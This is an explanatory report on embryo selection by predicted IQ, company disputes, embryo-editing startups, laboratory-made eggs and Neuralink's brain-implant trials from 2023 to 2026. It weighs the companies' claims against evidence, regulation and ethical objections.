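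Herasight tested ImputePGTA on six embryos from four families who already had the resulting children, so it could compare the reconstructed genomes with the real ones. Four of the embryos had been through an older test that collects much more data, and only two had the sparse data that ImputePGTA is meant for. For those two, the reconstructed and real genomes had a correlation of 0.96 at variants that differed between the parents. The average error in a polygenic score was 0.16 standard deviations, or about one IQ point.

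Herasight expects from theory that parents will lose 5–10% of the benefit of selection compared with having the embryo's true genome. Two embryos are too few to confirm that. The method also cannot find a mutation that neither parent carries, because it copies everything from the parents.

### How many IQ points parents can expect

With 16% of variation explained, the selection-gain formula gives an average gain of 4.9 IQ points from the best of five embryos:

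15 × 0.4 × 0.707 × 1.163 ≈ 4.9

When Alexander first used Herasight's calculator, it gave 5.9 IQ points for five embryos and up to 9 for twenty. The company later lowered the bottom of its range to 5.3. The difference comes mainly from how Herasight treats errors in the test.

UK Biobank's 13 questions take only a few minutes, and people's results change a good deal when they take the test again. The correlation between two attempts is about 0.61. Random noise in the test hides part of the real connection between genes and ability, so Herasight divides the observed effect by the square root of 0.61:

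0.355 ÷ √0.607 ≈ 0.456

Putting each version into the formula gives these gains over an average embryo:

| Effect used | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 20 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 16% of variation explained | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Between siblings, uncorrected | 4.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Between siblings, corrected for test noise | 5.6 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

The "up to 9" is therefore a reasonable estimate for twenty embryos if the correction is right. There is a good case for the correction, because parents care about a child's ability, not luck on a short test. A different statistical method that combined several tests gave nearly the same corrected effect. But the correction assumes that everything the short test misses is random noise, and that a better test would measure the same ability. The corrected effect was also lower in the American children, at 0.408, which would give 5.0 points from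 five embryos.

Few couples have twenty embryos suitable for transfer. Failed transfers reduce the gain further. If each transfer has a 50% chance of success, the gain from selecting among five embryos falls from 4.9 IQ points to about 2.8.

Alexander argued that higher earnings alone would probably cover the price. Using an estimate of $670 a year for each IQ point, he valued six points at $160,800 over a 40-year career. He acknowledged that this sum counts a dollar earned in 50 years the same as a dollar spent now. If the child starts work at 22 and earnings are discounted by 3% a year, the six points are worth about $48,000 today, slightly less than Herasight charged.

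### Nucleus's 14.3 points

In September 2026, Nucleus introduced a set of models called Vitruvian and published a technical document about them. The document gave a larger number, an expected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, and 10.8 among five. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* described the document that November.

Those are the differences between the embryos with the highest and lowest scores. Parents who don't screen are unlikely to pick the worst embryo every time, so the fair comparison is with an average one. That halves the figures to about 7.2 and 5.4 points. Nucleus's own method also gives 7.2.

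Nucleus tested the model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank and said it explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families. Putting 19% into the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos, so the numbers are consistent with one another. Herasight's sibling result corresponds to about 13%, or 21% after correcting for test noise. The two predictors perform about equally well if Nucleus's 19% includes a similar correction, but Nucleus's is much better if it doesn't. Either way, Nucleus's predictor would have improved greatly in about a year, since Alexander had credited it with a gain of only about one point in 2025.

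On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that the evidence did not show Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It also objected to claims about height, eye colour, hair colour and disease risk. Nucleus said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

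Nucleus's average and the NAD's objection could both be right. Using Herasight's corrected effect of 0.456, if siblings' IQs have a correlation of about 0.5, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more intelligent adult about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. Over thousands of families, that advantage would produce a real average gain, but a couple choosing between two embryos would still pick the wrong one about a third of the time.

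### The companies accuse each other

Herasight attacked all three of its competitors when it launched. Genomic Prediction had advertised one reduction in diabetes risk as 38%, calculated for unrelated people. Herasight recalculated it for siblings and got 27%. Genomic Prediction replied that it clearly explains on its site how it calculates the figures. The explanation was in a hover-over note, while the calculator itself described the benefit as that of "selecting from 5 embryos".

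Herasight also pointed to Genomic Prediction's 2022 paper, in which 11 of 20 diseases showed no statistically significant reduction in risk between siblings. The scores for those 11 may still work a little, since the samples for many diseases were small, but the paper did not show that they do.

Orchid had also included age in its accuracy figures for diseases other than Alzheimer's. Herasight calculated that this made a type 2 diabetes score explaining about 5% of liability appear to explain 17%. Orchid had given a more comparable measure for diabetes in a footnote. After the criticism, it added an Alzheimer's result without age and defended its original comparison.

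Herasight made more serious accusations against Nucleus. It examined five Nucleus reports for adult customers and concluded that many of the scores were old ones from a free public catalogue. Nucleus's ADHD score used 12 variants, and the company implied that it explained 3–6% of the variation, while the leading published score used 2.3 million variants and explained about 1%. Herasight also found that Nucleus advertised screening for spinal muscular atrophy but did not list the gene responsible for 95% of cases. Herasight assumed that the embryo product used the same technology as the adult one. Nucleus said it had validated its models internally and would publish the results.

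In October 2025, Nucleus answered the complaint that it did not test its scores within families. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr et al., 2025) tested disease scores developed with data from 1.5 million people, but it did not cover IQ. Sadeghi was an author, as was Nathan Treff, who had moved to Nucleus from Genomic Prediction. At about the same time, Nucleus released nine disease models, named Origin, and let others download them, which Herasight had not done with its IQ score.

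Nucleus Genomics' announcement, *Genomics Goes Public*, promised couples with five embryos a "greater than 50% risk reduction" in common diseases. The less common the disease, the more plausible this is. A score that explains 20% of liability would cut a 10% lifetime risk by about 55%, to 4.5%, but a 30% risk by only about 40%, to 18%.

In November 2025 Nucleus put more than 1,000 advertisements in New York subway cars, with slogans including "Have your best baby" and "IQ is 50% genetic". TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025) noted that the company could not offer the service in New York State. Critics alleged that Nucleus had used AI-generated testimonials and plagiarised a research paper. Sadeghi responded by accusing competitors and did not answer most of the specific charges.

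The IQ slogan was misleading even if its number was right. The number refers to heritability, the share of the differences in IQ between people that is associated with genetic differences of every kind. A company's score captures only part of that share. Even Nucleus's 2026 model explained 19% of the differences in IQ, well under half of what the slogan might lead a passenger to expect.

### Objections from doctors, geneticists and bioethicists

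ASRM opposes both polygenic screening in clinics and any selection for nonmedical traits. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had also advised against clinical use of the screening, and the European Society of Human Genetics called it unproven and unethical in 2022.

The companies' best answer to doubts about effectiveness is evidence from siblings, most of which appeared after the geneticists' statements. Direct proof would take decades, but Herasight argues that siblings are a close substitute, since embryos from one couple are genetically siblings. That is a strong argument about the genetics, but doctors can't tell from it whether the scores will lead more couples to go through IVF, or lead couples to discard more embryos.

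The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues against IQ prediction in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, published in The Infinitesimal. He cites an analysis of 813 traits in which the average polygenic score explained 1.6% of the variation, while age, sex and detailed ancestry explained 7.5%. The comparison is a useful warning about genetic scores in general but is less relevant to embryos, which do not differ in age and barely differ in ancestry. If Herasight's results are right, its IQ score also explains ten times as much variation as the average score in that analysis.

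Other objections would apply even if the predictions were perfect. The bioethicists Arthur Caplan and James Tabery worry that parents who paid for an optimised child will expect one but get a child much like any other. The essay *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) agrees with them and adds that treating babies as products to optimise is dehumanising and leads towards eugenics. Fechtel's *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) argues that companies such as Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

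Sadeghi denies that the service is eugenics "by any stretch", because it gives parents information and leaves the choice to them. That choice distinguishes it from the forced sterilisations of the twentieth century, but it does not address Fechtel's worry, since parents can feel pressure to use a voluntary test.

Psychiatric geneticists have warned that screening embryos for mental illness could increase stigma. Alexander replies that the same objection would rule out treating any illness. He accepts that rich families will benefit first but expects the price of analysis to fall, as the price of DNA sequencing did. But IVF itself costs about $15,000 in the United States, and its price has barely dropped in 25 years.

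### What the law allows

No US federal law forbids parents from choosing an embryo by predicted IQ, and ASRM's opinions do not bind clinics. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, but Nucleus says its software is not one because it never recommends which embryo to implant and does not present its trait predictions as diagnoses, according to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025).

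Germany's Embryo Protection Act makes genetic testing of embryos a crime, with two exceptions, neither of which covers selection for IQ. Doctors may test when the parents' genes create a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, and they may test for serious damage that would probably cause a miscarriage or stillbirth. An ethics commission has to approve each case.

France generally allows embryo testing only for couples likely to have a child with a particularly serious and incurable genetic disease, and the laboratory may look only for that disease. French clinics also cannot offer routine chromosome tests outside research, so most French couples would not have the data that ImputePGTA needs.

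In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act permits embryo testing for serious inherited conditions and chromosome problems, but not for IQ, height or polygenic disease risk. Patients have a legal right to their own data, however, and in December 2025 The Guardian reported that some had asked their clinics for the raw results of chromosome tests and sent them to Herasight in the United States for IQ and health predictions. The UK regulator said clinics should not use such predictions to choose an embryo, but patients who know the scores can still tell the clinic which embryo they prefer.

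## 2023–2026: Companies that want to edit embryos or make eggs in the laboratory

Embryo selection can only pick from the embryos a couple produces. Two technologies would loosen that limit. In vitro gametogenesis (making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory) would give a couple far more embryos to choose from. Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so a child could have variants that neither parent carries.

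### What a hundred embryos would add

In the selection-gain formula, the number of embryos matters only through mₙ, the expected maximum of n random draws. With a score that explains 16% of the variation in IQ, as Herasight reports for its own, each unit of mₙ is worth about 4.2 IQ points:

| Embryos | mₙ | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.6 |
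| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 16.3 |

Choosing the best of 100 embryos gives a couple only slightly more than twice the gain of choosing the best of five, because the bell curve thins out very quickly toward its tail. A couple would need about 3.5 million embryos to expect one that is at least five standard deviations above their average.

TsviBT's example of a 50-point rise in IQ needed a genetic score ten standard deviations higher. The best of 100 embryos would score about 1.8 standard deviations higher. Laboratory-made eggs could get further if scientists selected repeatedly, turning cells from the best embryo into new eggs or sperm, using those to make more embryos and choosing again. Each round would also add chances for errors in the cells.

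### Eggs from skin or blood cells

To make an egg, researchers turn an adult cell into a stem cell, then turn that into the kind of cell that normally gives rise to eggs. This cell has to halve its number of chromosomes and replace its epigenetic marks, which make some genes work only from the mother's copy and others only from the father's. An egg with the wrong marks could leave an embryo with two active copies of such a gene, or none, which can cause miscarriage or a growth disorder. Ordinary DNA sequencing would miss the problem because the DNA sequence would be correct.

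Katsuhiko Hayashi's laboratory in Japan made mouse eggs from skin cells in 2016 and raised healthy pups from them, though fewer than 4% of the transferred embryos survived to birth. In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a shortcut with human cells. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then made the egg discard half of the chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilised eggs grew for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it could not easily supply hundreds of embryos, but it might one day help an infertile woman have a genetically related child.

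Conception, a Silicon Valley startup, is trying to make human eggs for reproduction. Its founder and chief executive, Matt Krisiloff, also co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley's race to produce genetically engineered humans*. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and has invested in Preventive, wants to combine the two technologies. Mother Jones reports that he imagines a clinic that would make thousands of eggs from a client's blood or skin, screen the resulting embryos, edit the favourite and grow it in an artificial womb.

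### How scientists edit an embryo

In the older form of CRISPR, a guide molecule leads a cutting protein to a matching stretch of DNA, and the protein cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the break, sometimes by copying a piece of DNA that the scientists supply. The protein can cut in the wrong place (an off-target edit). Even when it cuts in the right place, the repair can delete or insert DNA letters.

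The Chinese scientist He Jiankui used CRISPR on embryos and announced the birth of twin girls in 2018. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He now says three healthy children came from the experiment, but nobody has independently checked their health, according to Zimmer (2026) in The New York Times.

In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tested such cuts in embryos it had made with one working and one defective copy of EYS, a gene involved in hereditary blindness. The researchers cut the defective copy and hoped that each embryo would repair it from the working one. The repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some lost the entire chromosome.

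Base editing, which David Liu's group at Harvard introduced in 2016, changes one DNA letter into another and nicks only one strand. On 1 June 2026 Egli's team released a study of base editing in fertilised eggs and two-cell embryos that patients had donated. They switched off PCSK9, a gene that affects "bad" cholesterol, by changing an A to a G. A similar change in HBG1 and HBG2 copied a natural variant that protects people against sickle cell disease. The researchers found none of the extensive chromosome damage they had seen in 2020.

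Another problem was that nearly 80% of the embryos were mosaics, in which some cells had a different edit from others or no edit, according to *科学家精确编辑人类胚胎基因，引发“定制婴儿”争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The team had first supplied the editor as mRNA, instructions the embryo uses to make the protein. Too much mRNA stopped the cells dividing, Egli told the Chinese science newspaper 中国科学报 for *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑，批评者担心引发商业化热潮* (2026). When the team injected the finished protein instead, many embryos developed normally to about the fifth day. Biopolitical Times' *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* points out that there were still off-target edits and unwanted changes at the target itself.

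Mosaic embryos are a serious problem for a clinic because no test can check every cell without destroying the embryo. If editing missed 10% of an embryo's cells, scattered at random, a five-cell biopsy would contain none of them 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the embryo would appear fully edited. A bad edit could also reach the child's eggs or sperm and pass to later generations.

Editing several genes at once is harder still. Egli guesses that scientists could combine "three or four, maybe even five" edits in one embryo. If each edit worked in 95% of cells, independently of the others, 77% of cells would have all five. With a hundred edits, fewer than 1% of cells would have them all.

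That makes editing a poor way to raise intelligence for now. If each edit added half an IQ point, which is a lot for one common variant, five edits would add 2.5 points, about as much as using Herasight's score to choose between two embryos. Preventing disease is a far easier target, since a single DNA letter can determine whether a child has sickle cell disease.

That June, a second team reported base editing in human embryos for a different purpose, to learn what a gene called NANOG does. They disabled the gene and found that embryos need it to form the future body, according to Newcastle University's *Base editing reveals role of master gene* (2026). Mouse embryos develop differently, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on safety tests in mice.

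### Bootstrap Bio

Bootstrap Bio had the most direct connection to fears about AI. In a 2023 essay about using gene editing to modify intelligence, the company's founders, Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, argued that everyone's life depended on whether "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians" could work out how to control advanced AI, and that very few people were clever enough to help.

Alexander and Swetlitz (2025) report in *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* that Denecke and Korpan began with gene editing in adults and later moved to reproductive cells. The change made their hopes for AI much harder to realize in time, because edited children would first have to grow up.

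The company was open about its interest in enhancement. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), it asked on its website, "why should only the smart have access to smart genes?" Denecke also suggested in a podcast that the company might test gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras.

Bootstrap Bio's early investors included Malcolm and Simone Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates. Malcolm Collins shares the founders' concern about AI, and told Mother Jones that humanity is finished unless human cognitive abilities improve significantly. The company was still looking for money in June 2025, about 18 months after it started. It stopped work late that year, and Denecke said the reason was lack of funding.

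### Preventive

Preventive launched in 2025 with almost $30 million, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Its backers include Armstrong, Sam Altman and Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin. The company's other co-founder, Lucas Harrington, studied under Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He also started the gene-editing company Mammoth Biosciences with her.

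Preventive is a public benefit corporation, a business committed to a social purpose as well as profit. It says it wants to learn whether new editing tools can safely correct devastating genetic conditions in future children. One of its advisers co-invented prime editing, which can rewrite a short stretch of DNA without cutting both strands. In a recent study of ordinary body cells, prime editing caused unwanted insertions or deletions in fewer than one in 500 edits. That is encouraging, but it does not show how well the tool would work in an embryo.

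Embryo editing is appealing partly because it might cost much less than treating patients. Gene therapies for patients often cost millions of dollars because the treatment has to reach enough cells in the right organ. Harrington estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

Preventive says its research is still preclinical, meaning it has not begun human trials. It has considered working abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, and failed to arrange a collaboration with at least one important research group.

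Some of Preventive's backers have wider interests than the company. Armstrong has written about children who are "less prone to heart disease" and have "stronger bones", according to Business Standard (2025). Altman wrote in 2017 that superhuman AI and genetic enhancement would both happen, and that people might avoid being left behind by merging with machines. Neither statement shows that Preventive plans to enhance intelligence or help with AI safety.

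### Manhattan Genomics and Origin Genomics

Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur who had left college on a fellowship from Peter Thiel, announced a company called Manhattan Project in the summer of 2025 and soon renamed it Manhattan Genomics. Her co-founder was Eriona Hysolli, formerly head of biological sciences at Colossal Biosciences, which works on reviving extinct species. Tie promised to work openly and told NPR that "we draw the line at disease prevention".

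The company planned to start with mice, then move to primates, human cells and finally human embryos, according to NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot*. The company stopped work at the end of 2025 after the founders fell out. Hysolli said the dispute was over an entity Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, while Tie said the dispute was about corporate governance (Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*).

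Tie launched a new company with much the same goal, Origin Genomics, on 19 March 2026. The company says it will work only in the United States, on severe inherited diseases with well-understood causes. Its research plan concentrates on making edits more accurate, reducing mosaicism and looking for off-target changes. If the law changes, it also hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to avoid passing on faults in the small amount of DNA outside the nucleus.

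In September 2026 Origin was testing its repair technology in cells, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. Tie is more definite about the company's present aims than about the distant future. Asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, she paused and said "right now, the technology is not ready for that", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*.

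Nucleus, the embryo-screening company, may become a competitor. Nathan Treff, its chief clinical officer, co-wrote the Columbia study, and the company will pay for the next stage. Nucleus describes embryo editing as a future part of its "Genetic Optimization" service. Egli firmly opposes using the method to improve traits.

### Who would need an edited embryo

The strongest medical case for editing embryos involves couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease. Embryo selection cannot help if, for example, both parents have two faulty copies of the gene behind sickle cell disease. Such couples are very rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described by Undark, estimated that they would account for fewer than a dozen US births a year. A 2020 report from the US national academies and Britain's Royal Society suggested that there could be up to 200 such couples in India for the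 blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

Most other carriers can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore thinks that talk of curing disease is a cover and that the companies' "sole purpose is 'baby improvement'". When Manhattan Genomics approached him about working together, he urged the company to stop. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotech company Nucleostream, also thinks the medical benefit is small, but he argued at a June 2025 conference organised by the Berkeley Genomics Project that enhancement was the only good reason to edit embryos.

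Urnov's argument is strong for the diseases the companies usually mention, though it doesn't prove what their founders want. It also leaves out patients with very few embryos. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who advises Preventive, would begin editing with couples who have no unaffected embryos. If editing proved safe, she would consider repairing embryos for older women who might otherwise need many rounds of IVF.

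Amato's wider use has a timing problem. Scientists usually inject the editor into a fertilised egg, days before a clinic can test the embryo, so they would have to edit healthy embryos along with affected ones. Egli's team plans to try editing embryos at about 100 cells, when clinics already take biopsies. Doctors could then edit only the affected embryos, but the editor would have to reach many more cells, which could make mosaicism worse.

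The Columbia study also shows how hard it is to define a disease-only company. The edits were not meant to fix a disease-causing mutation in the embryos. Lowering a healthy child's future risk of heart disease can be described as either preventive medicine or enhancement.

People in the field disagree widely about timing. Berry said a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Amato guessed in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use, while three professional groups for gene and cell therapy said the safety research would take much more than a decade. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) opposes any clinical use for at least ten years. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, worries that rich people will not wait, since a suitable IVF and genetics laboratory might cost only a few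 million dollars, and that they could end up with seriously ill children.

### Legal limits

Congress effectively bans US clinical trials of pregnancies with edited embryos through its annual spending bills. For about a decade, these bills have included a clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials, which companies can't run without the agency's permission. The clause has to be renewed each year, so Congress could end the ban by leaving it out.

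Privately funded scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory, according to the Bloomberg report reprinted by Jewish World Review. Federal money cannot pay for research on human embryos, which helps explain why Egli turned to Nucleus. Tie has suggested that state "right to try" laws, which give some patients access to experimental treatments, could be a way around the federal restrictions.

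Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China also prohibit editing embryos for reproduction. Mother Jones reports that new Chinese rules in 2025 made some manipulation of reproductive cells possible under government supervision, and He Jiankui expects both China and the United States to legalise reproductive editing soon.

Companies would also need permission from the owners of the technology. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, which licenses base and prime editing, told Undark that its written licences forbid human germline modification. Nonprofit laboratories can use the tools for internal research without a written licence, but a company could not rely on that exception to sell edited embryos.

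## 2024–2026: Brain implants move from first patients to a pivotal trial

On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. By November 2026 more than 30 people had one, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the company permission for a pivotal trial, the late-stage study whose results support an application to sell a medical device. Other companies' implants have helped people speak, read or grasp objects. All these volunteers had lost abilities to injury or disease, and the trials measure how much function an implant can restore.

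### The first patient's threads come loose

In the magazine profile *The Merge*, Vance writes that an accident at a lake in 2016 left Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down. Arbaugh controlled a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth.

Before the operation, doctors scanned Arbaugh's brain to find the area that became active when he tried to move his hand and arm. A surgeon in Phoenix removed a circle of skull over that area, and Neuralink's robot inserted 64 threads carrying 1,024 electrodes. Arbaugh went home the next day and was soon playing online chess and the strategy game *Civilization VI*, according to the *PRIME Study Progress Update*, Neuralink's report on its first human trial.

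Over the next few weeks, some of the threads pulled back from Arbaugh's brain. Air trapped in his skull after surgery may have contributed by widening the gap between the implant and the brain. An electrode that has moved away from a neuron can no longer pick up its electrical pulses, so his control of the cursor got worse. Musk later said that only 10–15% of the electrodes (about 100 to 150 of the 1,024) were working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

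Neuralink made up for the loss with software. It changed the recording method to make more use of the combined activity of many neurons, which an electrode can detect even when it is too far away to pick out individual cells. It also improved the decoder and the on-screen controls. Neuralink reported that Arbaugh's performance recovered and then more than doubled the previous record for cursor control through a brain implant.

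The recovery weakens the case for adding electrodes. If 100 to 150 were enough for Arbaugh to set a record, most of the others were unnecessary for moving a cursor. Extra electrodes may matter more for speech or for controlling a robotic arm, which require more information.

Neuralink changed the surgery for its second patient, Alex, in the summer of 2024, limiting the brain's movement during the operation and leaving a smaller gap beneath the implant. A month later the company had seen no thread retraction, but only 39% of Alex's electrodes worked, slightly below the average of about 46% in the company's 2019 paper on rats.

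Alex, a former car technician with a spinal cord injury, moved a cursor less than five minutes after connecting the implant to his computer. On his second day he designed a mount for his charger in 3D design software. He also used the implant with a mouth-operated joystick to move and aim at the same time in a shooting game.

### Measuring cursor control in bits per second

Neuralink measures cursor control with a game called Webgrid. One square on a grid lights up, the user clicks it, and another lights up. Researchers usually convert the result of such a test into bits per second, which takes account of speed, mistakes and the number of squares:

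Bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) ÷ t

Here N is the number of squares, C is the number of correct clicks, W is the number of wrong ones and t is the time in seconds. A correct click on a grid of 900 squares is worth log₂(899), or about 9.8 bits. Someone who makes 50 correct clicks and two wrong ones in a minute scores:

9.8 × 48 ÷ 60 ≈ 7.8 bits per second

In a 2017 Stanford study, three people with older, wired implants controlled a cursor at 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, reached 8.0 in 2024. A later participant, Nick, passed 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Neuralink's engineers score about 10 with a mouse.

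These comparisons are rough because the studies used different grids and the company publicises its users' best scores. But the improvement from 2017 to early 2026 was large, roughly threefold, and the best users now control a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person. Musk predicted in 2024 that implants would beat the old record "by orders of magnitude", which they had not done by early 2026.

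Daily hours of use are better evidence of an implant's value to the people who have one. After the trial's first year, its three participants were using the implant on their own for an average of 6.5 hours a day, according to The Debrief. Tesla North describes a medical student, Sebastian, who uses his for up to 17 hours a day to study and annotate papers. Arbaugh has gone back to school to study neuroscience.

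### From one recipient to thirty

Neuralink treated its first patients slowly, sped up in late 2025 and then slowed down again:

| Date | People with the implant |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1 |
| August 2024 | 2 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| September 2025 | 12 |
| January 2026 | 21 |
| June 2026 | 26 |
| November 2026 | More than 30 |

The business site Founded gives the patient counts for September 2025 and January 2026, and Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* gives the June count. Most of the increase in late 2025 came from one hospital in London. Its surgeons operated on seven people between October and December, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

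At the end of 2025 Musk said that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to almost entirely automated surgery. About ten more people received the implant between January and late November 2026, or about one a month, down from about two a month in autumn 2025. If "high volume" means large numbers of patients, Neuralink did not achieve it, but it may have built many more devices than it implanted, because regulators limit how many people can join an early trial.

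The small number of patients also limits what can be known about safety. Neuralink's published updates on its first two patients describe smooth recoveries apart from the loose threads. Even if none of 30 patients had developed a complication such as a serious brain infection, its true rate could still be almost 10%, because at that rate a group of 30 would have no cases about one time in twenty. Some problems also take years to appear, and most participants have had their implants for less than 18 months.

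### Turning attempted speech into words

Some Neuralink participants type by imagining finger movements on a keyboard, and Tesla North reports speeds of up to 40 words a minute. A second trial, VOICE, instead decodes the words a person is trying to say.

Speech decoders usually work in two stages. The first uses the activity of neurons that control the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx to estimate which sounds the person is trying to make. The second uses a language model to find the most likely words. If the first stage cannot distinguish "b" from "p", the language model can still select "take a bath" over "take a path" because it is the more likely phrase.

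On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a word error rate of 5.8%, or about four wrong words a minute at that speed. The participant has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

Neuralink plans to enrol about six people who can no longer communicate because of ALS, stroke or spinal cord injury. The main outcome is the number of harmful events related to the device or surgery in the first 12 months, and speech performance is a secondary outcome, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026).

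The result is impressive but hard to judge. Neuralink has not said whether the participant was copying given sentences or speaking freely, and 虎嗅网 notes that 75 could be the average speed or the maximum. The company had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the trial when it announced the result. Its cursor records also became public through company posts and interviews, so outside scientists have had little chance to check the underlying data.

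University teams had already published comparable results. In 2023, a Stanford team reported 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of the same size and an error rate of 23.8%. The same year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute with a severely paralysed woman and animated an on-screen face to speak for her.

The strongest evidence about everyday use comes from a University of California, Davis study published in *Nature Medicine*. A man with ALS used the university's speech implant at home for 19 months, totaling more than 3,800 hours and 180,000 sentences, or over six hours and about 300 sentences a day. His family can help start and stop the system. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that the man works full time and uses the implant without researchers present.

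The UC Davis implant has 256 electrodes, a quarter as many as Neuralink's, and wires that pass through the skin. Neuralink's main advantage is a complete wireless product. Neuralink itself makes the threads, robot, implant and software, which should make it easier for many hospitals to offer the same treatment. The company has not yet shown that its speech system stays accurate for months.

### The LINK trial

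On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced permission for its pivotal trial, called LINK. The company described it as the first US pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. The earlier trials were feasibility studies, which test whether a device is safe and useful enough to justify a larger study.

LINK will enrol adults with severe paralysis caused by ALS. Faisal (2026), in *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*, describes tests of practical abilities such as moving a cursor, typing and operating assistive technology. Enrolment has opened, and Neuralink expects several US hospitals to take part. A participant will go through these steps:

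1. Doctors check the person's health and scan their brain.
2. The person has the implant surgery under general anaesthetic.
3. The person learns to control devices by imagining hand movements.
4. Researchers monitor the implant's safety, reliability and performance for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026).

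Neuralink has not said how many people it will enrol. The number matters because a trial of 20 people could show that the implant lets them use a computer but would probably miss a dangerous complication that affects one person in 50.

Choosing participants with ALS makes the two-year follow-up harder. The disease gets worse and often kills people within a few years of the first symptoms, so some participants may die of it before the study ends. Others may lose some control as the disease progresses, and researchers will have to distinguish that decline from one caused by a failing device. But people with ALS have an unusually strong reason to accept the risks of surgery, because many eventually lose every ordinary way of communicating.

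The FDA's permission covers only the trial. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that even a successful study would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell the implant. The company would have to submit the results in a separate application. If the last participant has surgery in late 2027, the full two-year results will not be available before late 2029.

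### What the rivals have shown

Paradromics implanted its device in its first long-term patient in June 2026, a Michigan woman in her sixties whose motor neuron disease has made her speech very hard to understand. According to Paradromics, her first freely chosen sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say." By September she was using the implant to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

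The company says the system decoded that sentence and a longer one without a mistake. It did not report a speed or an overall error rate, so nobody can compare her results with those from Neuralink or UC Davis. In October the FDA let Paradromics recruit participants from anywhere in the United States. Previously, they had to live within a four-hour drive of one of the study's three hospitals.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second, over 20 times Neuralink's first reported performance, but no person has communicated that fast through an implant. Paradromics played sequences of tones to sheep and used recordings from the hearing area of their brains to work out which tones they had heard. This is a good test of how much information the electrodes can pick up, but it measures something different from Neuralink's figure because the sheep did not have to decide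 anything or control a cursor.

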